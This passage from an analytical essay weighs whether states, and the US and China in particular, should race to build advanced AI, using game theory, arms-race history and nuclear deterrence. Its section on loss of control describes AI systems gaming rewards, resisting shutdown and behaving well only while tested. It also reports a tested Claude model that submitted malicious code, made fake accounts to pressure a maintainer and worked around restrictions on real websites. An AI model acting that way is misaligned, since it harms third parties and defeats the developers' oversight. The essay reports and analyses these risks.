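Jervis used two games to show how states can end up arming even when neither wants to. In each, two states choose whether to build a weapon or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below rank the outcomes for our state from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The rival has the same preferences with the roles reversed.

| We | The rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
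|---|---|---|---|
| hold back | holds back | 3 | 4 |
| build | holds back | 4 | 3 |
| build | builds | 2 | 2 |
| hold back | builds | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, we would most like to have the weapon alone. Building it gets us a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds too. Building is better in either case, so we don't have to guess what the rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, and we both end up with 2 when we could both have had 3. If the game is played only once, a promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each side would still gain by breaking it. But states that expect to meet again can punish a broken promise.

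The stag hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. In an arms race of this kind, the outcome we like best is that nobody has the weapon. Building is now a mistake if the rival holds back, because it gets us 3 instead of 4, but it is still right if the rival builds. Our choice therefore depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. Call that probability *p*, and treat the rankings as amounts. On average, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is greater than one half.

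Premise 4, that rivals will build regardless of what we do, is true in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, a rival builds only if it expects us to build, so a state that builds because it accepts premise 4 may lead its rival to build too.

The threshold of one half depends on how bad it is to be the only one without the weapon. If that meant conquest, we might score it −9 instead of 1, and we would then have to be about 92 per cent sure that the rival would hold back before doing so ourselves. If our older weapons would keep us fairly safe anyway, we might score it 1.5, and a one-third chance that the rival would hold back would be enough. Jervis thought that fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and he cited the hydrogen bomb debate, in which the two sides disagreed about this danger. Vice President Vance, quoted in Lawfare,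 worries that a pause in AI could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Someone who believes that would need to be very sure that China would pause too before agreeing to one.

The game two states are in depends on whether each would rather be the only one with the weapon or have nobody own it. A would-be conqueror wants to be the only owner, and a peaceful state may too, if a monopoly would protect it against its rival's future governments. A state is more likely to prefer a world without the weapon if it gives only a brief advantage, is expensive or endangers its owner. Arms manufacturers and armed forces can push a government the other way, since they benefit from the weapon even if the country doesn't.

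Poison gas in the First World War looks like a failed stag hunt. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre notes that Germany became interested in gas partly because it feared what France was developing. Soldiers on both sides suffered more as a result, and neither army gained much.

People often assume they are in a prisoner's dilemma without checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models competition over AI as one. In this model, a country's security equals its own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by the intensity of the rivalry. A country that pauses for safety always loses by this measure, because safety isn't part of it. The paper's justification for leaving safety out is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a later one. Governments may think this way, but that doesn't show they are right. If the payoffs included the risk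 of losing control of AI, the game might no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

Jervis found an older example in a 1903 memorandum by W. G. Nicholson of the British army, about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, because the worst outcome was for only Russia to do so. Jervis pointed out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Truman left out the same possibility when he asked about the hydrogen bomb, "Can the Russians do it?"

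### Is anarchy what states make of it?

Alexander Wendt, an American political scientist, argued in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992) that the lack of a world government does not by itself put states into either game. States, like two strangers who meet where there are no police, become enemies or friends through how they treat each other. Wendt later observed that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, although a theory based only on military power would predict the opposite.

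One of Wendt's main examples was the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who tried to end the Cold War by giving Western governments less to fear. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return. Realists reply that he had little choice because the Soviet economy was failing. They also argue more generally that nobody can be sure of a foreign leader's intentions. Mearsheimer thinks a state would be foolish to stake its survival on a guess about intentions, which can change overnight. Jervis agreed that even sincere leaders cannot bind their successors.

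Canada's recent experience supports both sides. For about a century Canadians did not seriously prepare to defend themselves against the United States. Then an American president began talking about taking over their country. A realist can say that Canada had trusted American intentions for too long. Wendt could answer that Canadians became afraid in 2025 because of what Americans said and did, since the United States had been strong enough to conquer Canada throughout that century.

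Realists are right that states can't be certain of each other's intentions, but that alone doesn't show that they must arm. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, argues that Mearsheimer's assumptions about uncertainty, survival and rationality are each either untenable or too weak to support his conclusions, depending on how one reads them. If the assumption about uncertainty means that states know nothing about each other's intentions, it is false. Denmark, for example, has good reason to believe that Sweden won't invade. The weaker claim that states can't be completely sure is true, but a rational state acts on probabilities. In the stag hunt, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to do the same, and build if it thinks the chance is only 40 per cent. Evidence about the rival's conduct can therefore change what it should do.

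### Do arms races lead to war?

If premise 2 is right, arming should make states safer, but if the security dilemma is usually severe, arms races should make war more likely. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace tested the link between arms races and war by examining 99 serious disputes that involved great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that arose during an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only three of the other 71.

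That is a very large difference, and other researchers soon found problems with it. Wallace had counted each pair of countries separately, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases. His method could also count a pair as being in an arms race when only one country was arming quickly. Paul Diehl corrected for both problems in 1983. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up by both sides ended in war, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his data began without such a build-up. Later studies mostly found a real but smaller connection between arms races and war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite work by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl that found arms races were associated with a markedly higher probability of war when the two states were already rivals. Kempkey and colleagues note that the United States and China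 are already rivals.

Even this doesn't show that the weapons cause the wars. States that expect to fight buy weapons, so an arms race may be a symptom of the hostility that leads to war. The United States and the Soviet Union raced for four decades without fighting each other directly. The figures do count against the view that arming reliably prevents war, since rivals that race fight more often than rivals that don't. But as Glaser's distinction implies, some of those states may have been right to arm, because they would otherwise have fought from a weaker position.

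### When weapons can no longer protect a state

Premise 2 assumes that a state can survive by arming itself. In *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003), the historian Campbell Craig describes how the hydrogen bomb led Morgenthau to abandon that assumption. In the 1950s Morgenthau was looking for ways a great power could fight a limited war with nuclear weapons. By the early 1960s he had decided that such a war would probably not stay limited and would destroy whatever the two sides were fighting for. War had always been the last resort of power politics, but it no longer made sense between nuclear powers. He concluded that only an authority above states could protect people from these weapons, though he could not say how anyone would create one.

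Herz reached a similar conclusion in *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959). He thought people had accepted the modern state because its frontiers and fortresses formed a hard shell around them, but bombers and missiles passed over that shell. He hoped leaders would come to see humanity's survival as part of their national interest. A decade later he admitted that the state was proving more durable than he had expected.

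Waltz drew the opposite lesson. He reasoned that if a nuclear war would destroy both sides, governments would take great care not to start one, and the world could be peaceful without a world government. In 1981 he even suggested that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. In Craig's view, this faith in deterrence is how Waltz avoided Morgenthau's conclusion. The absence of nuclear war between great powers since 1945 seems to support Waltz, but it is also compatible with a risk that nobody would knowingly accept. If the chance of such a war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of getting through 80 years without one.

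Neither lesson supports a race for the lead. More weapons can't make a state safe if Morgenthau was right, and they add little beyond what it needs to retaliate if Waltz was. Waltz's lesson does support a threatened state that wants a deterrent. Mearsheimer made this argument in 1993, when he urged Ukraine to keep the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory because he thought nothing else would reliably deter Russia. Ukraine gave them up in return for written assurances, and Russia has invaded it twice since then. This is probably the best modern example in favour of premise 2, although Moscow controlled the launch codes and Ukraine might never have been able to use the weapons.

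### Is there an AI arms race?

In the same article as his count of disputes, Wallace defined an arms race as two or more countries of roughly comparable strength increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other and not for domestic reasons. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25.

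Scharre applied this test to AI in 2021 and concluded that there was no arms race. AI resembles electricity more than a missile, and most of its uses are civilian. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. When Rodriguez interviewed him in 2025, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and said that the real competition was over who could adopt the technology best. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most scholars agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, but accept that it could include one in military AI. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that profit drives most of the innovation and that the leading companies are not building weapons.

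The spending figures have started to change. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics in the 2027 fiscal year (DefenseScoop, *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, 2026). A year earlier it had asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, although the two categories don't match exactly. The whole defence request was 42 per cent larger than the current budget (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*, 2026), an increase far above Wallace's threshold.

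But the drone money was only a request, and most of it was for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget would have risen from $226 million to $54.6 billion. Only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026). The rest depended on a separate bill that senior senators already doubted in June (Novelly, *‘A terrible risk’*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's defence bill contains $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the group (*Defense, 2027*). The committee calls its total for defence the largest annual sum of its kind in American history after inflation, but at 3.22 per cent of national income it is well below the Cold War average. China's official military budget has been growing by about 7 per cent a year. So the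 United States may be approaching Wallace's threshold, but there is no good evidence yet that both countries have crossed it, or that AI is the reason.

Kempkey and colleagues similarly think that wars such as the one in Ukraine are speeding up military competition in AI, because armies everywhere can see what works. They are much less sure that this makes a war between great powers more likely, and think any increase in the risk may be modest.

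The definition also works poorly for AI, the competition that worries people most. Wallace counted military spending, but private companies pay for most frontier AI. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as Aschenbrenner argued, two countries could race to build it while their defence budgets barely grew.

Scharre thought military AI could be dangerous even without an arms race. He saw a security dilemma over speed. If one side lets machines make decisions because they are faster, the other may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. High-speed trading creates a similar problem on stock exchanges, but regulators require the exchanges to halt trading when prices move too fast. Without a world government, nobody can halt a war that way. Scharre also feared that armed forces would skip tests in order to deploy AI first. The Pentagon had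 already skipped tests without pressure from a rival. To keep to a schedule, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous loss of lift. The same loss of lift later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

Calling the competition a race can make it more like one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. In the stag hunt, a rival that hears American officials say that speed wins has good reason to lower its estimate of the probability that the United States will hold back. Once that estimate falls below the threshold, building is the rival's best choice, even if it would have preferred that nobody build.

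## Premise 3: whoever leads in AI gains decisive power

Before a state holds back, it needs some confidence that its rival will too, and how much it needs depends on what would happen if it came second. Premise 3 holds that AI would give the leader a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states. The hydrogen bomb gave no such advantage, since the United States led in it for years and still could not dictate terms to Moscow. People who expect AI to be different usually believe that it can speed up its own improvement and that it could disarm a nuclear power.

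### How a lead could become decisive

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If each model does more of this work than the last, progress could accelerate, and researchers call a very fast version of this an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the speed, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

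To give a country decisive power, faster research would still have to produce something that can defeat an enemy with nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang take the possibility that AI could do this seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with two scholars from the Carnegie Endowment, lists three ways it might happen. AI might find all of an adversary's nuclear weapons so that an attacker could destroy them at once. It might also disable the networks that carry launch orders, or make missile defences good enough to stop any weapons that were left. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find the weapons and billions of tiny drones that disable them. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, notes that a country with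 this power could demand tribute from everyone else, as Athens did, but is unsure that AI could provide such power.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The Spaniards had steel, guns and horses, but smallpox and many thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule also helped them win.

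In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) set two conditions for a decisive advantage. The leader's military power has to grow in a sudden leap, because rivals who saw a gradual rise would copy the technology, steal it or attack before the rise was complete. That power also has to overcome the other side's nuclear deterrent. Both conditions could conceivably be met, but a country could have the best AI in the world for years without meeting either.

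### Why a nuclear deterrent might survive

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the second condition can be met. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed war because a state no longer has to defeat an army before it can destroy the cities behind it. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet it is fairly safe from invasion as long as some of its weapons would survive an attack. A country with superb drones would still have to expect to lose some of its cities if it invaded a nuclear-armed state.

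Fearon then considers how a weaker state could respond to each new threat. If AI could break into its command network, the state could disconnect that network from all others. If missile defence became perfect, the state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities in advance, perhaps along drug smuggling routes. If a general chose between plans by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence could not predict the choice, at least until the order went out.

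His best argument is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. An enormous number of steps have to work the first time, while the enemy tries to stop them. AI could simulate the strike, but nobody could check the simulation's assumptions against a real case, so a leader who ordered the strike would be risking several cities on an untested forecast.

This is a strong reply to anyone confident that superintelligence would end deterrence, but it does not rule the possibility out. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people speculating about what a superintelligence could do to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if we may imagine any power at all, no defence is possible, and racing makes no sense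 either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

His countermeasures, such as hiding nuclear devices in cities, might also keep a state independent while making everyone less safe. Leaders could panic about a disarming strike that would never have worked. Sam Winter-Levy, one of the scholars Rodriguez interviewed, told 80,000 Hours that AI experts generally don't know much about nuclear deterrence and that nuclear experts don't always keep up with AI. Governments may therefore have to rely on advisers who each understand only part of the danger.

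Fearon's argument is less reassuring for the great majority of states, which have no nuclear weapons. Some have a nuclear ally, but the rest were already much weaker than the United States or China before AI, and even a lead well short of decisive could widen that gap.

### Armies change slowly and leads are short

If an AI system designed a brilliant swarm of drones tomorrow, somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to decide who flies the drones, who repairs them and which older weapons to give up. Fearon expects thousands of such decisions, with departments and officers pursuing conflicting aims. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument about society as a whole. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but think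 the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the models. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where someone can check the answer and its performance on open-ended tasks, which are very common in war.

Cyberweapons are the main exception. An attack program needs no factory, and a government can use it soon after writing it. If AI gives anyone a sudden military advantage, it will probably come first in cyberwarfare. But cyberattacks alone rarely conquer a country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that few cyberattacks have had much effect, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces.

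Slow adoption gives a rival time to catch up, and recent leads have been short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

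These figures compare downloadable models with closed ones, not China with the United States. They leave out any stronger unreleased models, so the real American lead may be longer. They also don't measure chips, factories or soldiers' skill. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the leader is about to pull far ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to expect that leads will stay short. Copying an advance is usually easier than making it. A rival can use distillation, as Anthropic says Chinese developers do, or steal the leader's model. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where only the highest level would keep out the most determined state spies. Suppose a decisive advantage required a model at capability level 30 while everyone else was at level 15. A rival who stole a level-28 model would immediately close most of that gap. An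 intelligence explosion could still let the leader advance faster than rivals could steal its models, particularly if the leader used its AI to improve its own security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard the question as open.

### Maven in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best recent evidence about military AI short of superintelligence. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps analysts sort intelligence and find targets. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from November 2026, Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

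Hegseth had written seven weeks earlier that speed wins. A force that can attack this fast has an obvious advantage, because its enemy has less time to move launchers or replace commanders. But the United States and Israel had much stronger air forces than Iran before anyone switched Maven on, so we can't infer from the war how much of their advantage came from AI. We can infer even less about what such a system would do against China, which has comparable software and a nuclear deterrent.

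One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

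The deaths are well established, but AI's role in them is unclear. Nobody has shown publicly that Maven proposed the school as a target, or that officers working more slowly would have noticed the mistake. If the intelligence was out of date, a human planner could have made the same error with a paper map. Speed still matters, because finding targets faster doesn't make the information about them any newer and leaves less time to question it. Even if a human makes every final decision, they may have too little time to make it well.

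### Winning without control

Everything so far assumes that the country that builds the most powerful AI will be able to use it. Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might themselves become a threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list this threat as the last of three risks of racing. The other two, losing the race and provoking a war, are familiar from older arms races.

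The risk of losing is simple enough. At most one side can win, and a country that starts a race has no guarantee that it will be the one. The risk of war grows out of premise 3 itself, since Chinese leaders who believed it would have a reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a trap. If China can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it may bomb the data centres. They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

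- China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to.
- The project might stay secret, but data centres on that scale are very hard to hide.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

Rendall and his co-authors are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over what looks like ordinary computing. Still, they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. A race could also cause an unplanned war. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than humans can step in. Weaker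 nuclear states might be tempted to let machines decide on retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of that kind.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe superintelligence could give decisive power to whoever builds it, which is why they advise against racing to it. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that comes too close, and they want governments to make this threat explicit to deter such projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threat might delay these projects but doubt it would work for long, since better algorithms will eventually let people train powerful models without vast data centres, and a government could mistakenly fire missiles at the wrong building.

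Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop them. This could happen without malice. Developers train models by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they can't see why a model acts as it does, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Nearly any goal is easier for a system to reach if it has more resources and isn't switched off. A system much cleverer than its developers might therefore resist them whatever its goal was, and might behave well in tests until it no longer had to.

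The attack on Hugging Face's systems by a swarm of agents in 2026 helped to change Amodei's mind. Another incident occurred that July, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says no harm resulted. When the testers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

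Anthropic reported the same month that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The incidents show that a model can identify an action as harmful and take it anyway, and that today's developers sometimes find out only afterwards. They don't show that a superintelligence would escape. People could still shut these systems down, so none of the incidents was a full loss of control, and some happened under conditions that made trouble more likely. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

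Premise 3 makes this risk worse, as Katzke and Futerman point out. An AI system that could overpower every foreign army could presumably overpower its owner's army too. And if its power came from a sudden leap, its developers would have had very little time to learn how to control it. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory could end American democracy. The prospect of decisive power is a large part of the reason to rush, but the more decisive AI is, the more dangerous rushing becomes.

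### An example with numbers

The argument for racing can still hold despite all this if losing to a rival is bad enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that leading in AI is worth 100 to us, a rival's lead is worth 0, and both sides holding back is worth 60. A catastrophe, such as a loss of control that kills most people, is worth minus *L*. If both sides build, each wins half the time, and there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If only one side builds, the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent.

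If both build, we have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, with an expected payoff of 50, and a 10 per cent chance of losing *L*. Building is therefore worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1*L*, or 45 − 0.1*L*. We calculate the values of the other outcomes in the same way.

| We | The rival | Value to us |
|---|---|---|
| hold back | holds back | 60 |
| build | holds back | 95 − 0.05*L* |
| build | builds | 45 − 0.1*L* |
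| hold back | builds | −0.05*L* |

If the rival is certain to build, we should build too only if 45 − 0.1*L* is greater than −0.05*L*, which means that *L* must be below 900. The gap in value between a rival's lead and a catastrophe would have to be less than nine times the gap between our lead and a rival's. If *L* is above 900, we should hold back even though the rival won't, because the danger we would add by building outweighs the value of our chance of winning. Whatever *L* is, both sides do better on the shared path than in a race, since 60 is always more than 45 − 0.1*L*.

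What we should do if the rival holds back also depends on *L*. Building alone beats the shared path only if *L* is below 700, in which case the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where building is better whatever the other does. Between 700 and 900, they are in a stag hunt. If *L* is 800, for example, we should hold back as long as the rival is more likely than not to do the same. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still be in different games, because one thinks a catastrophe would be worse than the other does.

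### Which numbers to believe

*L* is partly a moral judgement. A government that cared only about its own survival would score conquest and human extinction the same, which makes *L* zero. Katzke and Futerman describe such a government. If it builds superintelligence, it expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it doesn't, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it thinks would be just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, gambling with everyone else's lives. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implies that *L* is below zero. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he and his colleagues considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

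Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also ask how bad a loss of control would have to be before a state should pause. They compare that harm with the benefit of winning safely, and assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, its formulas make a joint pause stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, a state should pause even if its rival races. If the winner's advantage over the loser is only 70 per cent as large, the threshold for a stable joint pause falls to about 0.8.

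A state that "pauses" in this model keeps developing AI, but with maximum safety and less speed, and someone always wins in the end. In the same example, a state that pauses while its rival races still has about an 18 per cent chance of coming first. A state that stopped altogether would have no chance, so it would need a stronger reason to stop alone. The thresholds are therefore less encouraging for supporters of a moratorium than they look.

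The 15 per cent figure is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. These are opinions about something that has never happened. They are reason enough not to use zero, but a government can't tell from them whether the figure should be 2 per cent or 30.

The most important quantity in the worked example is the danger we remove by holding back alone, which is the difference between 10 per cent and 5. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that we would remove none. In their model for the research organisation RAND, exactly one of two countries develops human-level AI. That country gets a benefit *A* and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If only one country accelerates, the cautious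 one has a chance *x*, less than half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer the full harm of the added risk, *c*.

Accelerating against a cautious rival then brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is more than *c*, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, caution on both sides is stable. If the first country gets a benefit of 100, the second gets nothing and the cautious country has a 30 per cent chance of coming first, the dividing line is *c* = 20. But once the rival accelerates, caution is pointless however large *c* is, because the country bears *c* either way. If we put this assumption into the worked example by making the risk 10 per cent whenever anyone builds, we should always build if a rival does.

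The truth is probably somewhere between these assumptions. A lone racer can still cause a catastrophe, so our restraint can't remove all the danger. But a racer with nobody close behind would have less reason to skip tests, and there would be one fewer project that could go wrong. The RAND researchers also consider a longer game in which countries choose repeatedly until someone succeeds. Caution is then easier to sustain if the breakthrough still seems far off and slower progress brings large benefits in the meantime. That suggests agreement will get harder as superintelligence seems closer.

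The 100 and the 0 depend on premise 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful, and a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With these numbers it is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because a state that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Their conclusion therefore has to rest on their other claims, that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

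They could have made a stronger case with the same reasoning. If a lead in AI is not decisive, then coming second is not as bad as they first assumed, and the 0 assigned to it should rise as well. Suppose that in the worked example a rival's lead is worth 40, because our nuclear deterrent still works and we can catch up. The level of *L* above which we should hold back alone then falls from 900 to 500. The shared path also no longer always beats a race. It does so only if *L* is above 30, though hardly anyone who takes the danger seriously would put *L* any lower than that.

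A defender of racing can accept all of this but object that the example treats the two sides as equally careless. Aschenbrenner argues that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. Amodei wants a lead for much the same reason. If the rival would take fewer precautions than we would, letting it build the technology alone might raise the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 15. Building would then be right for every positive value of *L*, and the worse a catastrophe would be, the stronger the reason to build.

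This is the best argument for racing, and it holds even if leading doesn't bring world domination. The lead must be long enough to be useful, though, and three months would not allow much extra research. The leader must also be willing to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a test for dangerous behaviour is of little use to a developer that is in no position to act on a bad result. Rendall and his colleagues add that the Trump administration, which wants global dominance in AI, has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. A government that expects the winner to take everything will find it very hard to give up any of its lead, even to check whether it can control what it is building.

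## Premise 4 and past weapons: whether strong states hold back

How much of its lead a government can safely give up depends on what its rivals do next. Premise 4 is that they will build the technology whatever we do. The historical evidence for this is mixed. People who believe it often argue that states don't give up useful weapons, and that those that promise to are either naive or lying. But governments have lost wars without using their most powerful weapons, and South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs it had built itself. The Soviet Union, on the other hand, signed a ban on biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

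The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads during the Cold War and never fired one at an enemy. This doesn't refute premise 4, which is about building weapons, not using them. But many people accept the premise because they think no state will leave a useful option unused, and the record of non-use tests that belief.

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

Fear of retaliation may be enough to explain why the superpowers never used nuclear weapons on each other. It explains less about their wars against countries that had none. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, though either could have used the bomb and both still thought it useful enough to keep building more.

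Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argued that deterrence can't explain the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 unless a norm is also involved. She uses "taboo" to mean a prohibition so strong that leaders come to see using the weapon as wrong in itself and stop treating it as one option among others. Her later book of the same title applies the idea to four occasions on which American leaders considered using nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991.

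Some of the best evidence comes from people who disliked the taboo. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 record that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They would have had little reason to want this if the taboo had no effect. Truman had felt a version of it earlier, even though Japan had no means of retaliating. The diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, records that the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

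The rival explanation is prudence. In 1967 a study for the Pentagon found that nuclear weapons would have few good targets in Vietnam, and that if Moscow or Beijing gave the enemy similar weapons, American bases would be far more exposed than enemy forces. Before the Gulf War, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had his staff work out what nuclear weapons could do to the Iraqi army. He wrote in his memoirs that it would have taken a considerable number to seriously damage a single armoured division spread out in the desert. That he asked for the calculation at all is some evidence that the taboo was weaker than Tannenwald suggests.

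Researchers have used survey experiments to try to separate the two explanations, at least for the American public. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked people to imagine that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear missiles. The expected number of civilian deaths was the same for both. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Most of those who opposed nuclear use seemed to worry mainly about setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies.

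*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) made the moral choice starker by recreating the American situation of 1945 in an imaginary war with Iran (Stanford News, 2017). Respondents could support either a ground assault that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or a nuclear strike on a city to force a surrender. In a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that 60 per cent approved of the strike if it killed 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost 60 per cent still approved if it killed two million. In later experiments in the United States and India (described in Lawfare), between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear use even when a foreign country was doing it. None of the targets in these experiments had nuclear weapons.

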